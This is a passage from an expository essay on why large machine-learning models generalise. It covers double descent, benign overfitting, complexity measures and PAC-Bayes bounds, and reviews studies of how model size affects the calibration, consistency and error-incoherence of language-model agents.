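*Double Descent* (2024) attributes the phenomenon to ordinary underfitting. The error falls the second time because the larger models finally contain terms that approximate the truth. In the paper's simulation, the true relationship includes fourth powers, which the models include only once they have more parameters than examples. This explanation seems right for misspecified models, but it cannot explain the falling noise term in the isotropic example, where no model lacked any terms it needed.

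*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) works out when the second descent goes lower than the first. It never does if the features are isotropic and capture all of the signal. If they miss enough of the signal it can, though the error eventually rises again as the model grows. The second descent can also go lower if the features have the right structure, for example if many features are each a noisy measurement of the same few hidden variables. Each extra feature then adds information about those variables, and for natural choices of the settings the error keeps falling as the model grows. Pixels are plausibly more like this than like independent features, since thousands of them may depend on one object and the light falling on it.

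Structure of this kind can also make fitting noise harmless, which is known as benign overfitting. Suppose five strong features with variance 1 carry all the signal, and 10,000 weak features with variance 0.001 carry none. With 100 examples and σ² = ‖β‖² = 1 as before, the minimum-norm solution fits every training value exactly, yet its excess error is only about 0.06, compared with 0.05 for least squares on the five strong features alone. The solution spreads the noise across the 10,000 weak features, where it has almost no effect on predictions for new data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) analyses a similar case. Roughly, for overfitting to be benign, the weak directions must far outnumber the examples, but their combined variance (10 here) must be small compared with the number of examples.

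These conditions are demanding. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that overfitting in linear regression is generally not benign if the model is misspecified. This is consistent with Hastie and colleagues' findings, because a larger model can beat a smaller one and still fall short of the best achievable error, which is the standard for benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) says that the phenomenon is far less well understood beyond linear regression. Nobody has checked whether the conditions hold for anything like the hazard classifier.

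### Does regularisation remove the peak?

A statistician might object that the peak is an artefact of careless fitting, because unregularised least squares is a poor choice with 100 examples and 90 features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients. Hastie and colleagues show that with isotropic features and the best penalty, it beats the minimum-norm solution at every model size. They also show that leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a model fitted to all the others, is enough to find that penalty.

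For the example in the table, the excess error with the best penalty is approximately

(√(1 + 4γ²) − 1) / 2γ, where γ = p/n

This gives 0.10, 0.59, 0.64, 0.78 and 0.95 for the five sizes, so the peak has gone. Early stopping, which ends training before the model fits the noise, has a similar effect. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has limited practical relevance for this reason.

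The objection is correct about the peak, but it hardly weakens the case for larger models, which does not depend on the peak. If anything, the peak made larger models look worse, and a developer who tested only sizes just below the threshold would wrongly give up on them. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* concludes that with enough labelled data and little label noise, larger models trained with early stopping generally do better than smaller ones.

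But even with regularisation, larger models aren't always better. In the isotropic example, the error with the best penalty still rises from 0.10 to 0.95 as the model and the problem grow. When the features share a few hidden variables, Hastie and colleagues find that very large models do best with almost no penalty. The difference depends on the structure of the data, so someone who knows only the model's size and training error can't tell which case they are in.

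### A bias towards simple solutions

When a network can fit the data in many ways, training tends to favour some over others. Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias because the objective doesn't specify it.

For linear models, the bias is well understood. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the coefficients to reduce the error. If they start at zero, every adjustment is a weighted sum of the training examples, so the coefficients stay in the space those examples span. With more features than examples, exactly one perfect fit lies in that space, and it is the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent therefore finds this solution even when the training objective doesn't penalize large coefficients.

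A larger model can also fit the training data perfectly in more ways, and some of the additional fits are smoother. Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with a random-feature network and found that increasing the number of features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm of the coefficients from about 695 to about 159 and produced a smoother curve.

However, a small norm can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm method and got a test error of 1.2%. When they applied a standard filter to the images before fitting, the error halved to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Hastie and colleagues caution that linear models match neural networks closely only when training barely moves the weights. Most networks learn their own features, which can change their behaviour considerably.

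Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, attributes good generalisation more to the model than to the training method. He argues that in a large network, far more of the weight settings that fit the data generalise well than generalise badly, so almost any search will find a good one. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks were competitive with normally trained ones. If that holds for large networks in general, it is strong evidence that gradient descent isn't essential. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards simpler solutions.

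### Does older theory already explain this?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple. Wilson replies that such a measure has existed for decades, and that examples of double descent go back to at least 1989.

Wilson starts from a polynomial of very high degree, with a penalty that grows with the power of x. This polynomial can fit anything, including pure noise, but it uses high powers only when low ones aren't enough. In his tests, a 15th-degree version did as well as or better than both a parabola and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data and however complicated the true curve. On this view, the degree-4 polynomial from the earlier example failed because nothing made it prefer low powers. Wilson uses the term "soft inductive bias" for such a preference, which discourages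 complicated solutions without ruling any out.

The theory he has in mind gives each possible trained model h a prior weight P(h), which the analyst must fix before seeing the data. For error rates, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n )

The size of the model class doesn't appear in the bound. If the analyst gives more weight P(h) to models that take fewer bits to store, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C for a model that compresses to C bits. A huge network can therefore have a small bound if its trained parameters compress well.

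This bound does distinguish true labels from random ones. Random labels in ten classes cannot be compressed, so ln(1/P(h)) is at least n ln 10 for a network that has memorised n of them. The added term is then at least √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, however large n is. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing about that network.

On true labels, the bound can give a meaningful guarantee, but only if the trained model can be compressed drastically. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, an added term of 0.10 requires the model to fit into about 1,400 bits, the space of 44 ordinary 32-bit weights. Wilson still cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights. That bound comes from a refinement called PAC-Bayes, which can reduce the number of bits needed by bounding a distribution of good solutions instead of a single one.

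Wilson seems to be right that an old theory can accommodate these networks, and he agrees with Zhang and colleagues that the VC bound cannot. But an analyst can't use the theory to predict that a network ten times larger will compress better, and learns how well a network compresses only after training it. The bound is also of little use to a tester, because held-out images measure the error far more precisely.

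### Scaling laws

Larger models have their best-known successes in language, and there the argument for size came from measurement more than theory. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that the test loss of language models falls smoothly as a power of model size, amount of data and computing effort. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, in the work known as Chinchilla, described the loss with the formula

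L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the average loss when the model predicts the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. If α were 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger would halve the A/N^α term.

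In this formula, a larger N always lowers the loss when the data is fixed, although never below E + B/D^β. But training compute grows roughly in proportion to N times D, so on a fixed compute budget a larger model gets less data, and past some size the loss goes up again. This differs from classical overfitting, because the larger model would still have the lower loss if it had the same data.

Later work has related these laws to the theory. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggests that the way developers train them may explain this. Wilson adds that many large language models are not overparametrised, since they have fewer parameters than pieces of training text. He also considers the laws consistent with the bounds he favours, some of which become tighter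 as models grow.

Wilson's remark about parameters limits what we can conclude from the laws. A language model that never fits its training text exactly is on the classical side of the interpolation threshold, where a larger model can do better simply because the smaller one was underfitting. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about ImageNet, estimating that a network might need a billion parameters to interpolate it, more than many networks used on it at the time had. The success of the largest language models is therefore good evidence that size lowers average error when data are plentiful, but weak evidence that fitting noise is harmless. Average loss also doesn't show whether the remaining errors are easier to anticipate.

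## Can a measure of complexity predict how well a model generalises?

Determining whether complex models generalise better or worse requires a numerical measure of complexity. Both sides have mostly used the number of weights, which is a poor measure because two networks of about the same size can differ by 33 percentage points in test accuracy. If a better measure predicted the generalisation gap from the trained model and its training data, the developers of the hazard classifier could also use it to work out how well the classifier would do on new photographs before collecting any.

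### Rademacher complexity

Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the actual training inputs. Give each of the n inputs a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the classifier f in the class that agrees best with the signs. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this best agreement over all draws of the signs:

R = average over σ of the maximum over f of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)

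Suppose the class contains only "always +1" and "always −1". With two inputs, half the time one of them matches both random signs and scores 1, and otherwise both score 0, so R = 0.5. With 100 inputs, R is only about 0.08, because random signs usually split almost evenly. A class that can fit every labelling has R = 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + R + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

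For a network that can memorise random labels, R is close to 1 and the bound is too loose to be useful. Allerbo and Schön point out that both Rademacher complexity and the VC dimension are also very difficult, if not impossible, to calculate in practice, because they depend on every function in the class. One response is to consider only networks with small weights, which lowers R. Many of the weight norms below come from bounds of this kind.

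### Effective parameters

Effective degrees of freedom, or effective parameters, describe how a fitting procedure uses its data. They measure how far each fitted value ŷᵢ moves when the observed value yᵢ at the same point moves:

effective parameters = sum over i of the average of ∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ

A model that always predicts the mean of the training data has one effective parameter, because raising any one of the n training values by 1 raises its fitted value by 1/n, and these n changes sum to 1. A lookup table has n effective parameters, and least squares with p features has p. The k-nearest-neighbours method has n/k, because it averages the k closest training values, including the point's own.

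The number of effective parameters predicts one kind of generalisation gap, the gap on new measurements taken at the training inputs. For squared error and normally distributed noise of variance σ², the expected gap is 2σ²/n for each effective parameter, as it was for each coefficient of the polynomials.

For a neural network there is no formula for the sensitivities, so Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, estimate them by perturbation. Their outcomes are 0 or 1 and cannot move by a small amount, so they flip labels:

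1. Pick a few examples at random, flip their labels and retrain the network.
2. Repeat with examples not yet flipped, until every label has had its turn.
3. Do the whole round many times, recording the labels and predictions.
4. For each example, fit a line to its predictions against its labels, and add up the slopes.

With 200 examples, ten flips at a time and 100 rounds, this takes 2,000 training runs. That is feasible for their networks, some of which have 26 weights, but not for an image classifier that takes days to train.

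Zhou and Landsittel compared the perturbation estimate with another estimate, the log-likelihood on the training data minus the log-likelihood under cross-validation. The two estimates agreed only when the model described the data adequately. Zhou and Landsittel consider the perturbation estimate more stable. The cross-validation estimate could not replace a test, because it is a generalisation gap measured on held-out examples.

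Effective parameters at the training inputs also cannot distinguish between models that fit the data exactly, because all such models have n of them. These models also all have an error of 2σ² on new measurements at those inputs. The polynomial of degree 4 was one example, with an error of 2.0. We have to compare these models at new inputs to see any difference between them.

### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

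Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that some well-known double descent curves come from increasing two kinds of complexity one after the other and plotting both on a single axis. In their forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues first grew a single tree until it could gain no more leaves, then added more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 MNIST images and also varied leaves and trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, the test error was U-shaped or L-shaped as the leaves increased. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees lowered the error until it levelled off. The double descent peak appeared only where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move or remove it by switching earlier. They found the same for boosted trees.

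Adding features to a linear regression has a different effect once the features outnumber the training examples. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution is then equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step compresses the features into n combinations, where n is the number of examples, without using the values to be predicted. The second fits ordinary least squares to those combinations. The number of fitted coefficients therefore stays at n, and extra features only improve the combinations. By controlling the two steps separately, they produced several peaks in test error, or a second descent in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

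They then extended effective parameters to new inputs. All of these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training values, so they define

effective parameters on new inputs = n × average sum of the squared weights

A tree with one training example in each leaf predicts by copying one training value, with weight 1, so it has n effective parameters. If a second tree copies a different value, averaging the two gives each value a weight of ½. The squared weights add up to ½, so this two-tree forest has n/2 effective parameters. It has twice as many leaves as a single tree but smooths over more of the noise. Rademacher complexity does not capture this difference, as Curth and colleagues cite work showing that it is no lower for forests than for single trees. When they plotted test error against effective parameters, the curve with a second descent became an ordinary U-shaped curve.

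This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The classical U-shaped error curve returns when complexity is measured by the effective number of parameters a model uses on new inputs, but a developer who keeps adding trees or random features still gets a lower error, or at least no higher one. Curth and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to deep networks.

### Feature similarity

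Allerbo and Schön object that this measure defines complexity through the generalisation error, so double descent disappears by construction. Their own measure uses only the model's features, the numbers that it combines into a prediction. For a neural network whose features change during training, they use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. If φ(x) is the feature vector of input x, the feature-similarity complexity is

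FC = 1 − average of cos²(angle between φ(x) and φ(x′))

over pairs of inputs. When the two vectors are parallel, the prediction at one input fixes the prediction at the other, and the pair contributes 0. When they are perpendicular, the model can change one prediction without affecting the other, and the pair contributes 1.

For k-nearest neighbours, the similarity is 1 if one point is in the other's neighbourhood and 0 otherwise. Each of the n training points has k − 1 of the other n − 1 in its neighbourhood, so

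FC = 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1)

With n = 20, this measure is 1 at k = 1, 0.79 at k = 5 and 0 at k = 20, where the model always predicts the mean. The effective number of parameters at these values of k is 20, 4 and 1. Both measures put the models in the same order, but the gaps between them differ in relative size.

FC and effective parameters rank forests of different sizes in opposite orders. Allerbo and Schön prove that the FC of an averaged model increases with the number of models in it, as long as those models are not perfectly correlated. The number of effective parameters on new inputs falls as trees are added. FC describes what the forest could represent, while effective parameters describe how strongly its predictions follow the training data.

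Whether double descent appears can therefore depend on how complexity is measured. When error is plotted against FC, the second descent remains for random Fourier features and forests but disappears for neural networks and boosted trees. In the MNIST experiment of Belkin and colleagues, each network below the threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while those above it started from random weights. The second descent begins exactly at this switch, and the larger networks are less complex by FC. When Allerbo and Schön started every network from random weights on CIFAR-10, the error still showed double descent against the number of hidden units, but not against FC. Allerbo and Schön suggest that high-capacity models adapt to the data more easily, without becoming more complex than necessary.

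The isotropic regression example, with 100 training examples, shows how little either measure reveals about test error by itself. There FC is 1 − 1/p, and the effective parameters on new inputs are 100 times the error from fitted noise:

| Features, p | FC | Effective parameters on new inputs, no penalty | Excess error, no penalty | Excess error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
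| 90 | 0.989 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 0.59 |
| 110 | 0.991 | 1,111 | 11.2 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 101 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The models with 10 and 1,000 features both have about 11 effective parameters, but without a penalty one has nine times the excess error of the other, because the effective parameter count does not account for the signal that a model misses. FC does not reflect the effect of a ridge penalty, which leaves the features unchanged. With 90 features, FC is therefore 0.989 whether the excess error is 10.0 or 0.59.

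Allerbo and Schön's objection is fair in that the effective parameters are a rescaled component of the test error. But in linear regression, anyone can compute them from new unlabelled inputs, which are often much cheaper than labelled ones.

### Norms, margins and flatness

Other measures use the trained weights. The simplest norm is the sum of the squared weights, or of their squared distances from their initial values. However, very different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, which multiplies the input by 3, replaces negative results with zero and then multiplies by 2. Changing the weights to 1 and 6 leaves the output the same for every input but raises the sum of squares from 13 to 37. The path norm avoids this problem by multiplying the squared weights along each path from input to output and adding up the products. Apart from scaling, it is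 36 in both cases.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A larger margin should mean a safer classification, but multiplying the last layer's weights by ten also multiplies every margin by ten without changing any prediction. Researchers therefore often divide a norm of the weights by the margin.

Flatness describes how slowly the training loss rises as the weights move away from a minimum. Intuitively, a flat minimum will still be good if new data shift the loss a little. But networks that compute the same function with different weights can differ in flatness. Suppose two versions of the small network make identical predictions, but the second weight is 2 in one and 6 in the other. Adding 0.1 to the first weight changes the output by 0.2 per unit of input in the first version and by 0.6 in the second, so the second is at a sharper minimum.

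Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, propose a measure that is less sensitive to this. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the curvatures of the loss in different directions and λ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on squared weights), the soft rank is

soft rank = Σ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

Each direction adds nearly 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above λ, and nearly 0 if it is far below. With λ = 0.1 and curvatures of 10, 1 and 0.001, the soft rank is 1.91. Raising the largest curvature to 100 increases the sum of the curvatures from about 11 to 101, but the soft rank only to 1.92. The soft rank is another count of effective parameters. Under certain conditions, including calibration, the expected generalisation gap is approximately the soft rank divided by n.

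### How well do they predict?

Jiang and colleagues in 2019 and Dziugaite and colleagues in 2020 compared many measures on a large scale, often checking only whether the measure and the network's performance moved in the same direction when they changed a training setting. Shoham and colleagues used the Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. They trained three small architectures on three image datasets and varied the amount of data, the weight decay, the learning rate and the batch size. All combinations of their settings would make 1,701 networks. These are the correlations between measures computed on the training data and the generalisation gap:

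| Measure | Kendall correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Soft rank, cheapest approximation | 0.68 | 84% |
| Sum of curvatures | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest curvature | 0.08 | 54% |

This is a good result for the soft rank, but the test was fairly easy. The images were 7 by 7 greyscale pixels, and the smallest networks had only about 4,000 weights. The strength of weight decay, λ, also varied by a factor of ten million. Strong weight decay tends to shrink the gap, and λ appears in the formula for the soft rank but not in the two measures that did badly. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect the weight decay itself. Correlations among networks with the same λ would show how much of it does.

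Shoham and colleagues also explain why training data cannot be enough when a model is overconfident. The soft rank must then be multiplied by the ratio of the model's squared error to its stated uncertainty. Suppose a two-class network gives every answer with 99% confidence. If 1% of its answers are wrong, it is calibrated and the ratio is 1. On training data it has memorised, it makes no errors and the ratio is 0.01. If 10% of its answers on new data are wrong, the ratio is about 10. The gap therefore depends on how often confident answers are wrong on new data, which can only be found by testing the network.

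Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, asked whether complexity measures stay the same when a model's performance does. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing. With one optimiser (the rule that updates the weights), the path norm, one such measure, started near 100,000 and fell as the data increased. With another optimiser, Adam, it was near 0.1 and moved up and down. When they lowered Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and a million and fell by a factor of 10,000 as the data increased. The test error was nearly the same in all three setups.

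Under Adam, the path norm also kept rising after the network reached 100% training accuracy, which took about 114 passes through the data. The same change in learning rate reversed the trend in the path norm as the number of wrong labels in the training data increased. Someone who saw only one of the two plots would draw the wrong conclusion about whether harder data produce larger norms.

They then took pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other and calculated by what factor each measure typically differed. With two datasets, three architectures, 28 combinations of settings and eight random starts, there were 1,344 runs:

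| Measure | Typical factor between networks with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| A flatness measure | 1.5 |
| A standard PAC-Bayes measure | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of how far each layer can stretch its input | about 10²⁸ |

A measure can be stable and still be useless, as the number of weights is: it scores perfectly here because it ignores everything that happens in training. Optimisers influence which function a network learns, and Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond to them, but only where the predictions change. They used a learning-rate schedule that inflates the weights without changing any prediction, in networks whose output does not depend on the overall scale of the weights. The norms and the PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude while the test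 error barely changed. They did not score the soft rank, so nobody knows yet whether it would pass.

### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds cover a distribution of networks, Q. If P is the prior distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n )

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from P. It is small when many networks that were plausible beforehand also fit the data.

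The measure that did best in Zhang and Louis's checks is of this kind, but its prior covers functions instead of weights. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights happens to fit every training label. For two classes, and with a network drawn at random from those that fit,

test error < 1 − exp( −[ln(1/p) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (n − 1) )

Here δ and γ are the allowed chances of an unlucky training set and an unlucky draw. With n = 10,000 and δ = γ = 0.05, the bound is 6.8% even when p is as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Random labels are far harder to fit. Averaged over all possible labellings, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives a bound of 50%, the error rate expected from guessing.

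Zhang and Louis also tested this bound by shuffling pixels. Applying the same shuffle to every image doesn't change the task for a fully connected network, and the test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. When the training and test images were shuffled independently, the error rose to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%. The bound was almost five times the actual error in the first case, but it rose when the error did. It also ranked three image datasets correctly by difficulty, whereas a standard PAC-Bayes measure based on the weights gave nearly identical values for all three.

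However, they had to approximate p with a Gaussian process, a model of an infinitely wide network. The approximation leaves out the optimiser and cannot represent a network that learns its own features. The bound therefore depends only on the architecture and the data, so it cannot help a developer choose between two trained versions of the same network.

The tightest bounds for image networks include compression bounds, such as the 16.6% bound that Wilson cites for CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis found that these bounds are tight mostly because the compressed network makes many errors on its own training data. As the training sample grows, the network's training error rises until it is close to its test error, while the complexity term stays almost flat. Such a bound is valid, but it explains little about the original network, which may make almost no training errors.

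For language models, the tightness of such a bound depends heavily on what counts as an independent example. Suppose a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, trains on 2 trillion pieces of text. If every piece were independent, the simple compression bound from the previous section would add only 0.07 to the training error rate. But neighbouring words are not independent. If the text consists of 2 billion documents and only whole documents count as independent, the bound adds 2.2 and guarantees nothing, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

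### What would it take to replace a test?

Zhang and Louis want anyone who proposes a measure to report whether it stays stable when changing the optimiser or learning rate leaves test error the same, whether it ranks datasets by difficulty, and whether it stops changing once training error reaches zero. These are reasonable minimum requirements, but a measure could meet all of them and still not replace a test, because even a perfect ranking of networks doesn't give the error rate needed to decide whether the hazard classifier errs on at most 2% of images.

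In a convincing experiment, one team would fix the formula and all its constants using one collection of networks. Another team would then train new networks, with architectures and datasets not used to choose the formula, and publish the predicted error rates before anyone ran the networks on held-out data. The networks should include some with the same training error but very different test errors, which are easy to produce by corrupting some of the labels. They should also include pairs with different weights but identical predictions, for which the measure must give the same value.

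A natural way to judge a complexity measure is by how many labelled examples a test would need to estimate the error rate as accurately. For a model with a true error rate of 10%, a test on 900 random images has a standard error of one percentage point, so a measure that typically misses by one point is about as accurate as that test. The hazard classifier has an error rate of 1%, and a measure would have to come within about 0.1 points to match the 10,000 labelled images that its developers already have. None of the experiments above comes close to showing such accuracy. The soft rank has the best correlation, but it ranks small networks and needs a correction that depends on new data. The function-space bound does give an error rate, but it was almost five times too high on an easy task.

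A less accurate measure could still be useful where labels are scarce, or where developers have reused their held-out data so often that scores on it are misleadingly high. It would not help with distribution shift, such as when a model trained on photographs without snow is given photographs with snow.

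## Do larger models fail less often and more predictably?

No measure of complexity can yet replace testing, so researchers have to run models to learn how size affects reliability. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes than smaller ones from the same family on the same tasks. It is less clear whether their remaining mistakes are easier to predict, partly because studies often change other things along with size. The larger model may also be newer, differently trained and more capable, and researchers may test it on harder tasks.

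### Separating reliability from accuracy

Suppose an AI agent handles refund requests for an airline, and it gets a particular request right with probability p = 0.8 each time it runs. Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. For this request, (2p − 1)² is 0.36. It would be 1 if the agent always succeeded or always failed, and 0 if it succeeded half the time.

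If an agent succeeds on 80% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row and a more than 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The chance of repeated success matters to an airline that lets the agent issue refunds unattended, but a programmer who can run an agent five times and keep the best result needs only one success.

Consistency is not the same as quality, because an agent can fail consistently. Consider two agents and ten tasks. Both always solve the same three, but the weaker agent never solves the other seven, while the stronger one solves each of them half the time:

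| Agent | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Solves a task five times in five | Solves a task at least once in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30% | 1.0 | 30% | 30% |
| Stronger | 65% | 0.3 | 32% | 98% |

The stronger agent does at least as well on every task, but its consistency is less than a third of the weaker agent's. If consistency falls as models grow, this may simply be because larger models sometimes solve tasks that smaller ones never solve.

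Calibration error is the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate. If an agent reports 90% confidence on 50 tasks and solves 40 of them, and reports 60% on another 50 and solves 30, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.05. Discrimination is how often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure, across all pairs of one success and one failure. An agent that reports 70% on every task and solves 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

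Robustness is accuracy after a change in conditions divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions scores 0.9.

### What happened when agents repeated their tasks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They excluded τ-bench's remaining 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

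Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also gave it five paraphrases of each task, made its tools fail with 20% probability, and changed data formats, for example from a 24-hour to a 12-hour clock. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. Another possible explanation, based on the two agents in the table, is that small models fail the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues give this explanation for why some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions than on easier ones. Averaged across the measures, larger models were still more reliable.

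The companies do not publish the number of weights in their models, so "size" here can only mean a model's place in its maker's range. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5 also differ in age and training. With only 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so modest differences between models on τ-bench may be due to chance.

Five runs also give a biased estimate of consistency. An agent that succeeded half the time at random would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. The expected score is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the true consistency, which keeps the models in the same order but shrinks the differences between them by a fifth. The conference version of the paper corrects a mistake that readers found in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so the preprint's consistency figures are unreliable.

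Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A user of a recent model can therefore better estimate how often it will fail on GAIA-like tasks, but not which tasks it will fail.

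Most agents coped well with failing tools, but merely rewording the question greatly reduced several agents' accuracy on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules in customer service. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, according to the language model that judged the transcripts.

One objection is that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but point out that current agents are far from perfect. The formula for consistency supports both points, because consistency falls as the success rate on a task rises from 0 to 50%, then rises again. At a 99% success rate, consistency is 0.96 and the chance of five successes in a row is 95%. A larger model may therefore be less consistent than a smaller one on hard tasks and more consistent on easy ones, even if size affects only the success rate.

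### Earlier findings on confidence and size

The effect of model size on calibration varies across studies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017) found that making image networks deeper and wider made them more overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) found that the best image models of the time were well calibrated. Within a model family, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary test images but better calibrated under distribution shift. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that larger language models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

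The best-known evidence against larger models is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), which compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The larger and more heavily trained models gave more correct answers, but they also declined to answer much less often, instead giving plausible wrong answers that people checking them frequently missed. The models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, so users could not safely stop checking answers, however easy the question.

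A more accurate model can be less reliable in this sense. For example, an old model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and decline the other 40, while its successor answers 60 correctly and 38 wrongly, and declines 2. The successor is right more often, but 39% of its answers are wrong, compared with 33% for the old model.

Zhou and colleagues' results cannot show that size was the cause, because many of the models that differed in size also differed in how much they had been trained to follow instructions. The models are also old now. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved, which suggests that overconfidence was not an inevitable result of scale. But Zhou and colleagues also found that larger models were less sensitive to rewording overall, though still sensitive to it in some cases, and this still seems to be true.

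### Do larger models make more random errors?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They adapted the classical split of error into squared bias and variance. Instead of retraining a model on different samples, they ran one trained model many times on the same question. Bias then measures how far its typical answer is from the correct one, and variance how much its answers differ from run to run. They define error-incoherence as

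error-incoherence = variance / (squared bias + variance)

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. For example, a small model with a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 10 has an error-incoherence of 0.5. A large model with a squared bias of 2 and a variance of 6 has an error-incoherence of 0.75, even though its answers vary less.

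Hägele and colleagues mainly tested the effect of size on Qwen3, a family of open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They sampled 30 answers to each of 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ranked the questions' difficulty by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As model size increased, error-incoherence fell on the easy questions and rose on the hardest group, though they call the rise noisy. They found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3, where error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise.

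They also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. The blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size in most of the experiments, and that several of the increases looked like noise. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that the relationship with size is complex, but that greater intelligence does not consistently reduce error-incoherence.

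Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more basic problem with the multiple-choice results. In those experiments, each run produces a single letter, and the calculation of bias depends almost entirely on the model's most common answer. If m is the share of runs that give this answer and g is the share that give the correct one, then for a single question, approximately,

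error-incoherence = (1 − m) / (1 − g)

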